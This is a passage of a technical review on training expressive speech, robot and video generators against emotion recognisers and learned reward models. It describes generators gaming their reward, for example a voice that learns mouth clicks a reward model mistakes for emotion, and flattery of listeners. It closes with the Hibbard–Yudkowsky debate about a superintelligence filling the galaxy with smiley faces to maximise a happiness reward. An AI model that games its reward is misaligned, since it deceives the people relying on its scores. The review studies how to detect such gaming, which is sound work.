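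Twenty listeners, each given eight samples, preferred Emo-DPO's voice to CosyVoice's in 88.7% of comparisons and chose CosyVoice's in 10.6%. emotion2vec's accuracy rose by seven points for neutral and surprised speech, by one or two for angry and sad, and not at all for happy. However, listeners didn't compare versions of Emo-DPO with and without the DPO loss, so their preference can't be attributed to the preference training alone. Removing only that loss left the speech's emotional similarity to the recordings unchanged at 98.87, but lowered prosodic similarity from 3.89 to 3.64 and raised word errors from 4.54% to 4.94%.

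*Emo-LiPO* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaced pairs of clips with ranked lists to teach degrees of emotion. If the request is for extremely happy speech, the list runs from extremely happy through moderately and slightly happy to neutral, with a different emotion last. A rule based on the prompts sets this order. The weight on each pair depends on how far apart the two clips are in the list. By the paper's formula, confusing the requested clip with a different emotion counts about nine times as much as confusing it with the next degree of happiness.

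All the clips came from gpt-4o-mini-tts, a commercial speech generator from OpenAI, so the ranking is correct only if gpt-4o-mini-tts followed its prompts. People checked this only for the development and test sets, where 91.2% of the samples passed. The researchers regenerated the failures but left the training set unchanged. If the training set was equally reliable, nearly one in eleven of its samples failed to show the intended order of intensity. The generator being trained also learns extreme anger from synthetic speech, which may not match what a listener would consider extreme.

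Five annotators preferred Emo-LiPO to a DPO version trained on pairs of different intensities. Emo-LiPO won 78% of comparisons for emotional expression but only 58% for control of intensity, which was the method's purpose. A 58% share could be due to chance if there were fewer than about 140 votes. An automatic measure, emotion2vec, labelled only 27.6% of Emo-LiPO's clips correctly, and only 39.5% after fine-tuning on the same synthetic collection. Lin and colleagues also tried ranking the clips by how close their pitch or loudness was to the target's, but both rankings worked less well than ranking by the prompts.

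In Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RLAIF-SPA*, AI models supply all the feedback. GPT-4o reads each text and writes target labels for its structure, emotion, speed and tone. Qwen2-Audio, a model that accepts sound, labels the generated clip, and the generator earns credit for each match. A speech recogniser supplies a penalty for word errors:

$$R = 0.7\sum_{k} w_k m_k - 0.3\,\text{WER},$$

where $m_k$ is 1 if label $k$ matches and 0 if it doesn't. If the four equal weights add up to one, a single additional match is worth as much as cutting the word error rate by 58 percentage points. A mistake that makes Qwen2-Audio hear the requested emotion would therefore pay very well.

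At least 20 listeners rated each sample. On audiobook texts, the average emotion rating rose from 5.33 to 6.53, well beyond the margin of error of about 0.7. The rises on sitcom dialogue (0.40) and Mandarin emotional speech (0.24) were within their margins. emotion2vec, which was not used in the reward, showed the same pattern. Its average accuracy rose by nearly seven points on the audiobook texts, for which GPT-4o had also written the test labels. On the Mandarin speech, it rose from 20.1% to 21.9%, where guessing among five emotions would give 20%.

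An ablation in the same paper is a partial check on the Korean result. When Yang and colleagues rewarded only correct transcription, emotion ratings stayed level on the audiobook texts and fell by almost 0.4 on the other two sets, though both falls could be due to chance. Overall quality ratings rose on all three sets, in some cases only slightly. The transcription reward didn't improve emotion ratings, but it also didn't ruin the voice as it had in the Korean study.

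### Models trained on listeners' judgements

People can't score every clip in reinforcement learning. One of the GRPO set-ups described earlier produced 128 clips per step. At ten seconds per clip, one listener would need about 356 hours to score the clips from 1,000 steps. So researchers collect judgements once and train a reward model to imitate them.

*GSRM* (Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, trained a reward model on 31,000 expert ratings of how natural synthetic conversations sounded. The training set held 62.8 hours of dialogue, with about seven raters per recording, so the raters spent roughly 430 hours listening. The model learned to describe a clip's pitch, loudness and timing in words before rating it. On dialogues from a different speech generator, its ratings had a correlation of 0.465 with the listeners' average.

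Shen and colleagues compare this with the agreement between people. They split each recording's raters into two random groups and found a correlation of 0.53 between the groups' averages, which they treat as an upper bound for any model. The bound is too low, because half the raters give a noisier average than all of them. The formula used earlier for charisma ratings, with $k = 2$, gives the full group's average a reliability of 0.69. A model that predicted the listeners' shared opinion exactly would have a correlation of $\sqrt{0.69}$, or 0.83, with that average. The reward model is therefore useful, but further from human judgement than Shen and colleagues suggest.

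It was still far better than the alternatives. Two widely used quality predictors, NISQA and UTMOSv2, correlated negatively with listeners' judgements on the main test set, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro when given the audio clips (−0.05). *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to score expressiveness, which is a different quality, but the result is a reason to check such a model's scores against human judgements first.

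The researchers then used their model as a reward for a conversational speech generator, with 9,200 spoken prompts. The model rated both what the voice said and how it sounded. Human raters found the trained voice more natural in 82% of comparisons and less natural in 12%. They also preferred its tone, pacing and intonation. This is the best evidence here that a reward learned from people can improve a voice without obvious gaming. However, it covers only one finished version, and the researchers didn't train a second voice on a different reward for comparison.

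Other recent models predict which of two clips people will prefer. In *REAL*, Song, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a judge model to point to particular moments in the audio before choosing. They compared it with two speech reward models, SpeechJudge and *UniSRM* (2026), and with large general-purpose models. The table shows how often each model's choice matched the human choice on Chinese speech.

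| Judge | Clear differences | Subtle differences |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-Judge | 84.4% | 65.4% |
| SpeechJudge | 83.0% | 58.5% |
| UniSRM | 80.8% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 79.8% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | 79.8% | 67.6% |

Random guessing would be right half the time. The subtle test has only 207 pairs, so each figure has a margin of error of about 6.5 points and the order of the top few judges is uncertain. Song and colleagues kept only pairs on which at least seven of ten annotators agreed, which removed the hardest cases. The judge's task in GRPO is harder still, because GRPO compares several clips of the same sentence from the same generator.

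Averages over many clips are more reliable. REAL-Judge ranked four speech generators in the same order as people did, although its win rates for two of them were off by more than 13 percentage points. A developer could use such a judge to compare finished systems, but it might still be unreliable on single clips.

Some of these errors are harmless in training. *M5-TTS* describes VoiceJudge, a reward model trained on about 100,000 human preference pairs. Swapping the order of the two clips changed which one it chose in 23 of 311 pairs. A generator can't exploit this error because it doesn't control which clip comes first, and a developer can reduce the error by scoring both orders.

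### When listeners disagree

In *SpeechCritic* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), three Japanese listeners compared each pair of Japanese clips with an English original. A randomly chosen listener agreed with the panel's majority 85.8% of the time. The listeners were more divided than this figure suggests, because each listener's own vote counts towards the majority. Three people choosing at random would reach 75%.

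The researchers used about 300 human-labelled comparisons to calibrate a large model, which then labelled more than 10,000 other comparisons to train a smaller judge. After its first stage of training, the smaller judge agreed with the human panel on 82% of the comparisons where the panel was unanimous. Where the panel was split, it agreed with the majority on 52%, which is hardly better than guessing.

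When raters disagree, it may be best for the reward to favour neither option. People rated 55% of comparisons on particular qualities, such as emotion or timing, as ties, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rated only 20% as ties. A judge that rarely declares a tie rewards the generator for changing its voice even where listeners hear no difference.

Huo and colleagues also tested which automatic measurements could predict the panel's verdicts. For emotion, they selected the difference in arousal between a clip and the original, but it was a weak substitute for asking people. On a score that averages performance over the three possible verdicts, it reached 36%, compared with 19% for predicting from the verdicts' frequencies alone. The best timing measurements reached 55%.

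### Preferences for exaggeration

Listeners can also reward the wrong thing while judging honestly. A more dramatic clip stands out in a side-by-side comparison, but the same delivery may become tiring over an hour. The effect would resemble what happens when a small set of emotion labels is gamed, except that people really did choose the exaggerated clips.

*EmphTTS* shows how much listeners' judgements depend on what they are asked. Its generator learned from a reward for stressing the right words. When 25 listeners chose the clip with better emphasis, they preferred its speech to the reference speech, which was also synthetic, by 54% to 36%. Votes on emphasis alone would have missed a weakness that appeared in a separate test, where listeners judged its speech clearly less human-like than real recordings, with an average of −0.95 on a scale from −3 to 3. The emphasis reward didn't cause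 that weakness, because the version without it scored −0.94.

The same study shows that automatic scores can differ from listeners' judgements. A detector that was not used in the reward gave the trained generator 0.75 for emphasis and Qwen3-TTS, a rival generator, 0.63. Listeners were almost evenly divided between the two, 45.7% to 44.8%.

Learned judges may favour intense emotion even more than people do. Huo and colleagues cite an audit which found that speech judges can rely too heavily on intensity and emotional delivery compared with human listeners, and that their written explanations rarely reveal this. A reward model with that bias would push a generator towards melodrama even if the people who labelled its training data preferred restraint. Shen and colleagues asked raters separately how vivid the speech sounded and whether its expression suited the conversation. Separate ratings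 can help, provided that a high score for vividness can't make up for unsuitable emotion when the ratings are combined into a single reward.

### A learned listener can be gamed too

Goodhart's law still applies to a reward model trained on human choices, since it applied to the proxy reward models of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which also learned from preference pairs. Using human labels keeps the reward model from copying an emotion recogniser's mistakes, but it still can't learn from them about sounds that were absent from the clips people judged.

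Some judges now explain their verdicts, but this offers only limited protection. Huo and colleagues found that judges could give persuasive explanations for wrong verdicts. Shen and colleagues taught their model to cite acoustic evidence from vowels, where most of the melody lies. That evidence would not include a mouth click between vowels, even though the click could lower the human ratings in the training data.

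Human feedback is therefore hardest to game when it is recent. Small rounds of 200 comparisons, like those in the Korean study, let people judge the generator's latest output. At 15 seconds per comparison, one person could finish a round in 50 minutes, though older listeners would tire sooner and one person's taste would be a poor guide. A developer could also let a learned model score most of the clips and ask people to check those with the highest scores, where gaming is most likely to appear.

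## How can one tell whether a higher emotion score is real?

When a developer trains a voice on a recogniser's score, a rise in that score shows only that the optimisation worked. The score can rise because the voice has become more emotional or because it has learned to make clicking sounds. Telling the two apart requires a held-out judge, meaning a listener or a model that had no part in the reward or its labels.

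A held-out recogniser can be more or less independent of the one used as the reward. A second network with different weights won't share the flaws that arose by chance while the first was training. But if both learned from the same acted recordings, both may treat any loud voice as angry. If one recogniser labelled the other's training data, the second has learned some of the first one's mistakes, even when their recordings and designs differ. The judge should also score finished audio, because a reward model that reads speech tokens can give a score that isn't reflected in the sound, as happened in the DiffRO experiment on sound quality.

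The source of the labels is the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose a recogniser, the teacher, labels the data from which a reward model learns. Write the reward as

$$R = V + T + P,$$

where $V$ is the clip's true expressiveness, $T$ is the teacher's error, which the reward model has copied, and $P$ is an error of the reward model's own. If all three are independent and normal with variance 1, the best of 16 clips has an average reward of 3.06, and each part contributes 1.02. The teacher, acting as judge, would give that clip $V + T$, or 2.04. This is well below the reward, so it looks like a sober second opinion, but it is still twice the true value. A judge with unrelated errors would give 1.02 on average.

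### Who judged the five systems

The table shows how far the five main emotion-reward systems separated the judge from the reward. emotion2vec+ large is a fine-tuned version of emotion2vec.

| System | Source of the emotion reward | Labels behind the reward model | Automatic judge of the voice | Listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i-ETTS | Recogniser reading spectrograms | The recordings' own emotion labels | A recogniser, not identified separately | 15 |
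| DiffRO | Model reading speech tokens | emotion2vec+ large | emotion2vec+ large | None |
| EMORL-TTS | Classifier based on emotion2vec, and a valence, arousal and dominance model | Not stated | emotion2vec+ large | 30 |
| RRPO | DiffRO's type of model, hardened | Probably emotion2vec+ large, then people | None | 20 |
| HPRO | Codec reading speech tokens | emotion2vec+ large, and a valence, arousal and dominance model | Models of the same kinds, similarity model not named | 18 |

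DiffRO is the clearest case of circular evaluation, since the same model supplied the reward model's training labels and scored the resulting voice. Gao and colleagues' test could therefore expose the reward model's own errors, but not errors inherited from the labels.

Nie and colleagues argue that HPRO avoids this problem because external models scored the finished audio, while the training optimised the codec's tokens. This protects against quirks of the codec itself, but emotion2vec+ large supplied the codec's sentence-level emotion labels, and the paper describes its measure of emotional similarity as consistent with that reward design. The paper doesn't name the model used to compute the similarity. Since researchers most often use emotion2vec for this measure, it was probably the same model that supplied the labels or a closely related one.

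Listeners in that study gave IndexTTS2 the highest rating for emotional fit, yet its similarity score was the lowest of the five systems. Nie and colleagues attribute this to IndexTTS2's intense, stereotyped emotion, which doesn't closely match the reference recording. If so, the two scores measure different things, and a gain in one is poor evidence of a gain in the other.

Liu and colleagues report recognition accuracy for i-ETTS but do not mention measuring it with anything other than the recogniser used in training. They trained the two comparison systems with the same recogniser. If it also measured accuracy, all three systems had been trained with the recogniser that scored them, though only i-ETTS used its output as a reward.

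A result can be real even if the automatic test for it is circular. EMORL-TTS took both its reward and its judge from the emotion2vec family, but listeners also recognised the emotions more often after reinforcement learning. Their judgements are the main evidence for that system, and the automatic score adds little. Wang and colleagues used only listeners to judge the voices in the RRPO experiment.

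### Recognisers on synthetic speech

Even a fully independent emotion recogniser can be inaccurate. *On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech* tests emotion2vec directly. The researchers transcribed recordings of acted emotional speech from the TESS collection and had speech generators produce the same words with specified emotions. Four annotators discarded every synthetic clip in which the emotion wasn't clear. A version of emotion2vec trained on human speech then labelled 99.6% of the human test recordings correctly, but only 15.3% of the synthetic clips. With seven emotions, guessing would give about 14%. On IEMOCAP, which has more varied sentences, accuracy fell from 71.3% on human speech to 49.6% on synthetic speech.

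When the researchers trained the recogniser on synthetic speech instead, it correctly labelled 91.8% of the synthetic TESS clips but 15.0% of the human ones. The synthetic clips therefore contain patterns that go with each emotion, but these differ from the patterns the recogniser had learned from human speech.

The comparison may exaggerate the gap somewhat. The annotators knew the target emotion and judged whether it was clear, which is easier than picking one emotion out of seven. Some clips that passed might therefore have confused a listener who didn't know the target. The recogniser had also trained on other TESS recordings, which helps explain its near-perfect score on human speech.

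To find the cause, the researchers passed human recordings through CosyVoice 2 one stage at a time. An emotion2vec model correctly labelled 83.9% of the originals, 82.4% after the vocoder rebuilt the sound, and 84.1% after the system converted them into speech tokens and back. When the language model generated the tokens from text, accuracy fell to roughly 30%. Even after the researchers removed clips with weak emotion, accuracy reached only about 50%.

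This complicates emotion rewards, because the language model is the part that reinforcement learning changes. Its token strings could become more like those of human recordings, which would make the speech easier for the recogniser to label without making it sound more emotional to anyone. The voice could also improve in a way that the recogniser misses.

Training a recogniser on both human and synthetic speech helped only with familiar generators. It labelled about 89% of synthetic clips correctly when it had trained on similar ones, but 49.4% of clips from unfamiliar generators. Other versions also penalised the network when its internal features revealed whether a clip was synthetic, or which vocoder or generator had made it. The best of these reached only 50.2% on unfamiliar generators. A generator under reinforcement learning keeps changing, so a recogniser adapted to its early speech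 may become less accurate as training continues.

How closely a recogniser agrees with listeners depends on the speech system it is scoring. Li and colleagues' results for EMORL-TTS and its rivals allow a rough check, because they give both emotion2vec's accuracy and listeners' accuracy for five systems and five emotions. Across these 25 pairs of figures, the correlation is 0.74. But an average over five emotions can look trustworthy while the score for one of them is badly wrong. Emotion2vec identified 91% of the angry clips from one rival, EmoSpeech, while listeners identified 51%. For CosyVoice 2, the figures for anger were 56% and 23%.

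### Similarity to a reference recording

Many papers measure emotional similarity instead of counting correct labels. A network such as emotion2vec turns each clip into a list of numbers called an embedding. The measure is the cosine of the angle between the embedding $a$ of the generated clip and the embedding $b$ of a reference recording:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}.$$

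Cosine similarity is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. But in *The False Resonance*, Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that random pairs of recordings scored between 0.92 and 0.98 with emotion2vec, so they subtracted the average embedding before comparing recordings, which spreads the scores out.

They then tested whether the measure follows emotion. For each reference recording, they chose one recording with the same emotion and one with a different emotion, and checked which the measure rated as closer to the reference. When all three came from one speaker and only the recording with the wrong emotion repeated the reference's words, emotion2vec was right in 20% of cases on one collection and 3% on another. Guessing would give 50%. Its fine-tuned versions were right in 50–53% of cases on the first collection. Speaker identity could skew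 the measure in the same way. A generator rewarded for this similarity could therefore raise its score by copying the reference's sound without conveying its emotion.

On synthetic speech, the fine-tuned versions agreed with people's choices in 52–65% of 400 comparisons. The lower figure is indistinguishable from chance. The comparisons were also fairly easy, since at least four of the five raters agreed on each, and both candidates copied the same voice and read the same words.

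In *Toward Human-Aligned Judgement of Speech Emotion Similarity*, the same group (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) later asked five annotators how much closer one of two synthetic clips sounded to a reference than the other. The annotators answered on a seven-step scale, from "A is clearly closer" to "B is clearly closer". The researchers trained a model, SES-Judge, on 2,974 of these comparisons and tested it on 848 others, which used a different collection of recordings and included two new generators. The table gives each judge's rank correlation with the average human rating, and how often it picked the clip that most annotators preferred.

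| Judge | Rank correlation | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| SES-Judge | 0.53 | 75.0% |
| WavLM recogniser, trained on valence, arousal and dominance | 0.48 | 71.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.38 | 60.6% |
| emotion2vec similarity | 0.31 | 65.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.07 | 3.2% |

Qwen3-Omni did so badly because it rated the two clips as equally close in 95% of cases, which counted as wrong. The other judges did better than chance, but even the best one picked the wrong clip in a quarter of the comparisons. People find the task hard too. In 176 of the 848 test comparisons, at most two of the five annotators gave the same answer.

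The researchers also added the synthetic clips to an emotion classifier's training data, assuming that each clip had the same emotion as its reference. The correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.36. If a generator often fails to convey the intended emotion, developers who adapt a recogniser to synthetic speech this way will train it on many wrong labels.

### Asking an audio-language model

A general model that accepts sound can answer questions about a clip, but it may judge the emotion from the words rather than the voice. *On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech* reports that Qwen3-Omni and GPT-4o Audio named the right emotion for 73.3% of clips on average in two collections where the words usually give the emotion away. In two others, where speakers read the same sentences with different emotions, the average was 19.6%. Telling the models to concentrate on the tone of voice made no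 difference. Such a judge would be more useless than misleading to a developer comparing versions of a voice on the same sentences, because its answers would hardly change with the voice.

Newer models are better judges, but their reliability varies by task. In *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most reliable judge overall, though the models as a group were still weak at naming an emotion from a long list. Many also rated synthetic speech as highly human, so their judgments of naturalness are doubtful. In *Style Amnesia* (2025), the emotion labels from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated at 0.49 with the labels most annotators chose for generated speech.

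General ratings follow a similar pattern. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compared ratings from three audio models with people's ratings on 60 synthetic clips per voice. The correlations ranged from 0.43 to 0.72 depending on the model and the voice, and the models' average ratings were always higher than people's. The gap varied between voices, from about 1 point to almost 16, so a developer can't assume it will cancel out when comparing two checkpoints.

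A speech judge can prefer emotional delivery without being biased, because such delivery may reasonably make speech sound better. For this reason, *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), an audit of acoustic shortcuts in speech judges, uses human preferences to decide which effects count as errors. Its recordings were all in English, and its listening study was too small to measure finer differences between languages, speakers or emotions.

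Small differences are a problem for automatic scores as well. *EmoVoice* (2025), which presents an emotional speech generator, reports a test in which 25 people rated 360 clips from six models. Emotional similarity broadly followed the human ratings but couldn't separate closely matched models. It may therefore fail to separate neighbouring checkpoints of one training run, which are about as closely matched as two models can be.

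### What to ask listeners

Listening tests can also miss gaming if raters judge only emotion. Emotion and naturalness need separate ratings, as in the RRPO experiment. Raters for *The False Resonance* judged emotional closeness regardless of sound quality. That is suitable for testing a similarity measure, but a voice full of clicks could still score well.

Emotion ratings from different papers also aren't comparable, because they measure different things. Listeners rated overall emotional expression for i-ETTS, and how well the emotion suited the meaning of the text for HPRO. For RRPO, they gave a single score for both expressiveness and how well the speech followed the request. EMORL-TTS's listeners had to recognise the emotion. A theatrical voice might make an emotion easy to recognise but suit the text badly. *Beyond Naturalness* (2026) treats emotional appropriateness as one of ten dimensions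 of synthetic speech, separate from intonation and speech rate.

Listeners shouldn't know which system made a clip. If they have to name the emotion, they also shouldn't know which emotion was intended. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) describes a good way to check synthetic clips. Five people heard the clips in random order without knowing the intended delivery. They answered the same question, such as whether the speaker sounded distressed, about each emotional clip and a matched neutral one. The answers for the neutral clips show how readily people say yes. If listeners call 80% of the distressed clips distressed but also 50% of the neutral ones, the distressed delivery accounts for only 30 points.

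Real recordings are a useful upper reference for synthetic speech. In *AffectSpeech* (2026), 16 listeners rated both for audio quality, intelligibility and naturalness, and answered separate questions about the accuracy and diversity of the emotion. When synthetic voices already score close to the maximum, as EMORL-TTS did for quality, asking listeners to choose between two clips can show a difference that a five-point scale would hide.

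### How many ratings are enough

Neither the RRPO paper nor the HPRO paper gives an interval for the difference between two versions of a voice, which is the quantity that matters. If the same people rate both versions of the same sentences, a developer can subtract one rating from the other before averaging. A strict listener is strict with both versions, and a dull sentence makes both sound dull, so subtracting removes much of the variation. If two averages each have a margin of 0.10, their difference has a margin of 0.14 when their errors are independent, but only 0.06 when the errors have a correlation of 0.8.

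With $L$ listeners who each rate both versions of $C$ sentences, the variance of the average difference is

$$\frac{\sigma_L^2}{L} + \frac{\sigma_C^2}{C} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{LC}.$$

Here $\sigma_L$ is how much listeners differ in their preference for the new version, $\sigma_C$ is how much the preference varies between sentences, and $\sigma_E$ is the remaining noise. Illustrative values for the three are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8.

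| Listeners | Sentences | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 200 | 0.14 |
| 40 | 50 | 0.15 |
| 40 | 200 | 0.11 |

Extra sentences can't make up for having few listeners, because the first term depends only on $L$. Treating the 1,000 differences from 20 listeners and 50 sentences as independent would give a margin of 0.06, a third of the correct one, and many chance differences would look real.

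### Following a training run

A developer can combine these measurements to find out when an emotion reward stops helping:

1. Before training, set aside one group of sentences for choosing a checkpoint and another for the final test. Write down how much naturalness the voice may lose.
2. Save the generator at regular intervals, including the version from before reinforcement learning.
3. At each checkpoint, synthesise the same sentences and plot the training reward, the score of a held-out recogniser on finished audio, and the word error rate.
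4. Have listeners rate emotion and naturalness at several checkpoints, in random order and without labels.
5. Stop at the last checkpoint before the reward keeps rising while the other measurements get worse.

The following numbers are made up. Forty listeners rate 50 sentences at each of six checkpoints, and the difference in average rating between any two checkpoints has a margin of error of 0.15.

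| Step | Training reward | Held-out recogniser | Word errors | Emotion rating | Naturalness rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 48% | 4.0% | 3.20 | 3.80 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 57% | 3.9% | 3.45 | 3.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 63% | 4.1% | 3.62 | 3.78 |
| 1,500 | 0.91 | 64% | 4.4% | 3.64 | 3.58 |
| 2,000 | 0.95 | 61% | 5.2% | 3.50 | 3.35 |
| 3,000 | 0.98 | 55% | 7.0% | 3.22 | 2.90 |

The best choice is the voice at step 1,000, because up to that point listeners' emotion rating rises by more than its margin of error and naturalness hardly changes. The held-out recogniser's score peaks later, at step 1,500, by which time naturalness has dropped by 0.20 and the emotion rating has gained only 0.02. The reward is a worse guide than the held-out recogniser. It is highest for the last voice, which listeners find no more emotional than the first and far less natural.

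In practice, these measures will often disagree. If listeners hear more emotion but the held-out recogniser's score stays flat, the recogniser may be poor at judging this voice. If its score rises but the listeners' ratings don't, it probably shares an error with the reward. If word errors rise as ratings improve, the cause may only be laughter or sobbing, so somebody should read the transcripts before treating the errors as damage. It also helps to score human recordings of the same sentences, because a generated voice that scores far above them, as FlexiVoice's did on Chinese text, may be gaming the recogniser.

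Listening tests take too long to run at every checkpoint. In the example, each person rates 300 clips, which takes 75 minutes at 15 seconds a clip. Automatic scores can narrow the choice, as long as listeners also rate checkpoints on either side of the one that scores best.

### When the judge becomes a target

Choosing the checkpoint that scores highest on a held-out recogniser is a form of best-of-n sampling, over checkpoints instead of clips, and the winning score tends to be too high for the same reason (the winner's curse). Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, and the recogniser would label 60% of each one's clips correctly in the long run. If each checkpoint is tested on 100 clips, chance alone gives its score a standard deviation of 4.9 points. If the results are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 69% on average. Testing each on 1,000 clips cuts this inflation from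 nine points to about three. Using the same sentences for every checkpoint also reduces it, because the checkpoints then share some of the chance variation.

Scoring more clips doesn't correct the recogniser's systematic errors. If the recogniser favours loud voices, a developer who uses it to choose checkpoints, reward weights and KL penalties over many training runs will gradually end up with a louder voice. This selection pushes the voice towards loudness much more weakly than a reward applied at every update would.

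The same thing can happen across a whole field. In *The False Resonance*, Tsai and colleagues warn that developers routinely use emotional similarity to choose between models before any listening test, and so may favour models that imitate the reference's sound, even when nobody trains on the measure. SES-Judge may soon lose its independence more directly. Its developers are considering it as a reward for speech generators, and any generator trained that way would need a different judge.

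The final test needs sentences, listeners and preferably a recogniser that played no part in choosing the checkpoint. If a disappointing result leads the developer to change the training, those sentences and that recogniser have become part of the selection, and the next version needs new ones.

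## What happens when the recogniser watches faces, gestures or the audience?

An emotion recogniser can score the performer, such as a robot or an animated face, or the person watching or listening. If it scores the performer, training can exploit its errors and produce artefacts, like the clicks and long pauses in speech. If it scores the audience, the system is rewarded for changing how a person feels, so even a recogniser that never makes a mistake can reward flattery.

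### Robots that move happily

Sripathy, Bobu and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Robots to Span the Space of Functional Expressive Motion*, wanted robots to do a job in an emotional manner, for instance to walk somewhere sadly. They used two simulated robots: a vacuum robot that collects dust in a two-dimensional world, and Cassie, a person-sized biped that walks around obstacles. Their recogniser is a small network $f_\theta$ that takes the robot's planned path and predicts valence, arousal and dominance, each on a scale from −1 to 1. For a task $\tau$ and a target emotion $e$, the robot looks for the path $\xi$ with the lowest cost

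$$C(\xi,\tau,e) = C_{\text{base}}(\xi,\tau) + \alpha\,\lVert f_\theta(\xi) - e\rVert^2.$$

The first term penalises doing the task inefficiently, and α sets how much style matters. Like DiffRO, the robot uses the recogniser's gradient, but it computes each path afresh instead of training a generator.

Penalising squared distance from the target discourages exaggeration. If the target is (0.8, 0.6, 0.5), a path that the recogniser places at (0.6, 0.6, 0.3) gets a style penalty of 0.08, while a more exaggerated one at (1.0, 1.0, 0.9) gets 0.36. A reward based on the probability of "happy" might have been higher for the exaggerated path.

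The way Sripathy and colleagues collected their labels also gives some protection. In each round, the robot planned paths against the current recogniser, a person labelled those paths, and the recogniser learned from all the labels so far. If the recogniser mistakenly scored a twitch as joyful, the robot would produce twitching paths in the next round, and the person could label them differently.

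Twelve people aged 20 to 27 each labelled 40 paths of the vacuum robot, which took 30 to 40 minutes. They then judged new paths meant to show sadness, joy, fear, confidence, anger or patience. They picked the intended emotion more often than chance (one in six) for all six emotions, though accuracy varied considerably between them. They more consistently told an emotion from its opposite.

But each person judged a robot trained on their own labels, and some people's angry robot jumped and moved its arms more than others'. The result shows that the method can learn one person's taste, not that a stranger would recognise the emotion. No people took part in the tests with Cassie. A program supplied both the labels and the verdicts, using rules such as judging dominance by the height of the robot's head.

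Sripathy and colleagues report no gaming, but they didn't look for it. Participants rated only the emotion, not how natural the movement looked, so an odd hop that someone had labelled joyful would count as a success. The penalty for inefficient movement limits such movements only when they slow the task down or waste effort.

*EmoReward* (2026) describes a facial emotion reward for the video generator HunyuanVideo 1.5 and tests it with three GRPO-type algorithms. A second model, which had not supplied the reward, scored the finished clips, and with two of the algorithms the trained generator beat the original on both emotion measures. This is a better check than DiffRO's, although the reward and scoring models both have CLIP in their names and may share some of its errors. Viewers are still needed to judge clips like the one in which a musician's smile fades into a fixed stare, which could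 be expression or an artefact.

For robot faces, *HAPI* (2025) proposes learning from human preferences instead.

### A machine that wants people to be happy

Sripathy and colleagues say it is unclear whether a robot should change its user's emotion or only reflect it. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had already proposed building machines to make people happy. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), he argued that laws can't control a machine much cleverer than people, because laws are ambiguous and the machine would find loopholes. He wanted to give it emotions instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result of this learning into more complex machines as their basic values, so that human happiness reinforced their behaviour and unhappiness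 discouraged it. The machines would also learn to predict future happiness and act on the predictions.

Hibbard warned that maximising average happiness might reward a machine for causing the deaths of unhappy people, and suggested a mother's love for each of her children as a better model. He also thought it risky for machines to want human company, so he suggested rewarding them when people wanted the machines' company. That would stop a machine from forcing its company on anyone, but would also reward it for making people dependent on it.

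Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used the proposal as an example of failure in a 2006 draft book chapter. He asked whether a powerful enough machine of this kind would fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". The two men then argued about it on public mailing lists.

In *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), Hibbard replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser that was more accurate than a human and would not be fooled by a smiley. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called the scenario contradictory because it assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a face.

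Yudkowsky (2006) answered that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as people would wish. Any superintelligence can tell a smiley from a human face, but its reward might still count both as smiles, and the training examples may not settle whether it does. In the essay *Magical Categories* he makes the point by counting possible classifications. As a small illustration, a black-and-white image of two by two pixels can take 16 forms, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, ways to sort those forms into smiles and non-smiles. After someone labels ten of the images, 64 ways still fit every label, and half of those classify any given unlabelled image as a smile. Which one the machine learns depends on how it generalises. With 256 by 256 pixels, the number of possible images alone is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶.

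Timing makes this worse, as Yudkowsky (2006) argued in an earlier email. While the machine is weak, it can't make molecular smileys, so nobody shows it one and labels it "not a smile". By the time it can make them, the reward from countless smileys outweighs its programmers' frowns.

### What the smiley argument assumes

In Hibbard's 2001 design, the reward comes from a separate recogniser that engineers train first and then freeze. A clever planner can therefore be attached to a poor recogniser without the contradiction Hibbard alleged, which would arise if the machine's own understanding supplied the reward. The voice with the mouth clicks was a modest example, since the planner produced fluent speech for a reward model that apparently mistook clicks for emotion.

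Yudkowsky's scenario of a galaxy filled with smiley faces depends on several further assumptions. The machine must be able to make whatever its recogniser wrongly accepts, whereas a speech generator can only choose tokens. It must also keep pursuing the reward in situations unlike its training, and the reward must grow with the number of smiles. If each living person contributed a score between 0 and 1, and only recognised people counted, extra smiles on one face would not raise the reward. To gain from filling the galaxy with smileys, the machine would have to make ones that the recogniser counted as people.

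Hibbard had dropped the frozen recogniser by 2004. In his revision, one learning process keeps updating a model of human happiness, reinforced by people's agreement, while another learns how to behave. Hibbard (2006) asked Yudkowsky to attack this stronger version, in which the machine also gives unhappiness more weight than happiness and assigns the dead the lowest possible value, so that killing unhappy people never increases its reward. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, since a machine rewarded for agreement could fill the world with tiny loudspeakers that voice approval.

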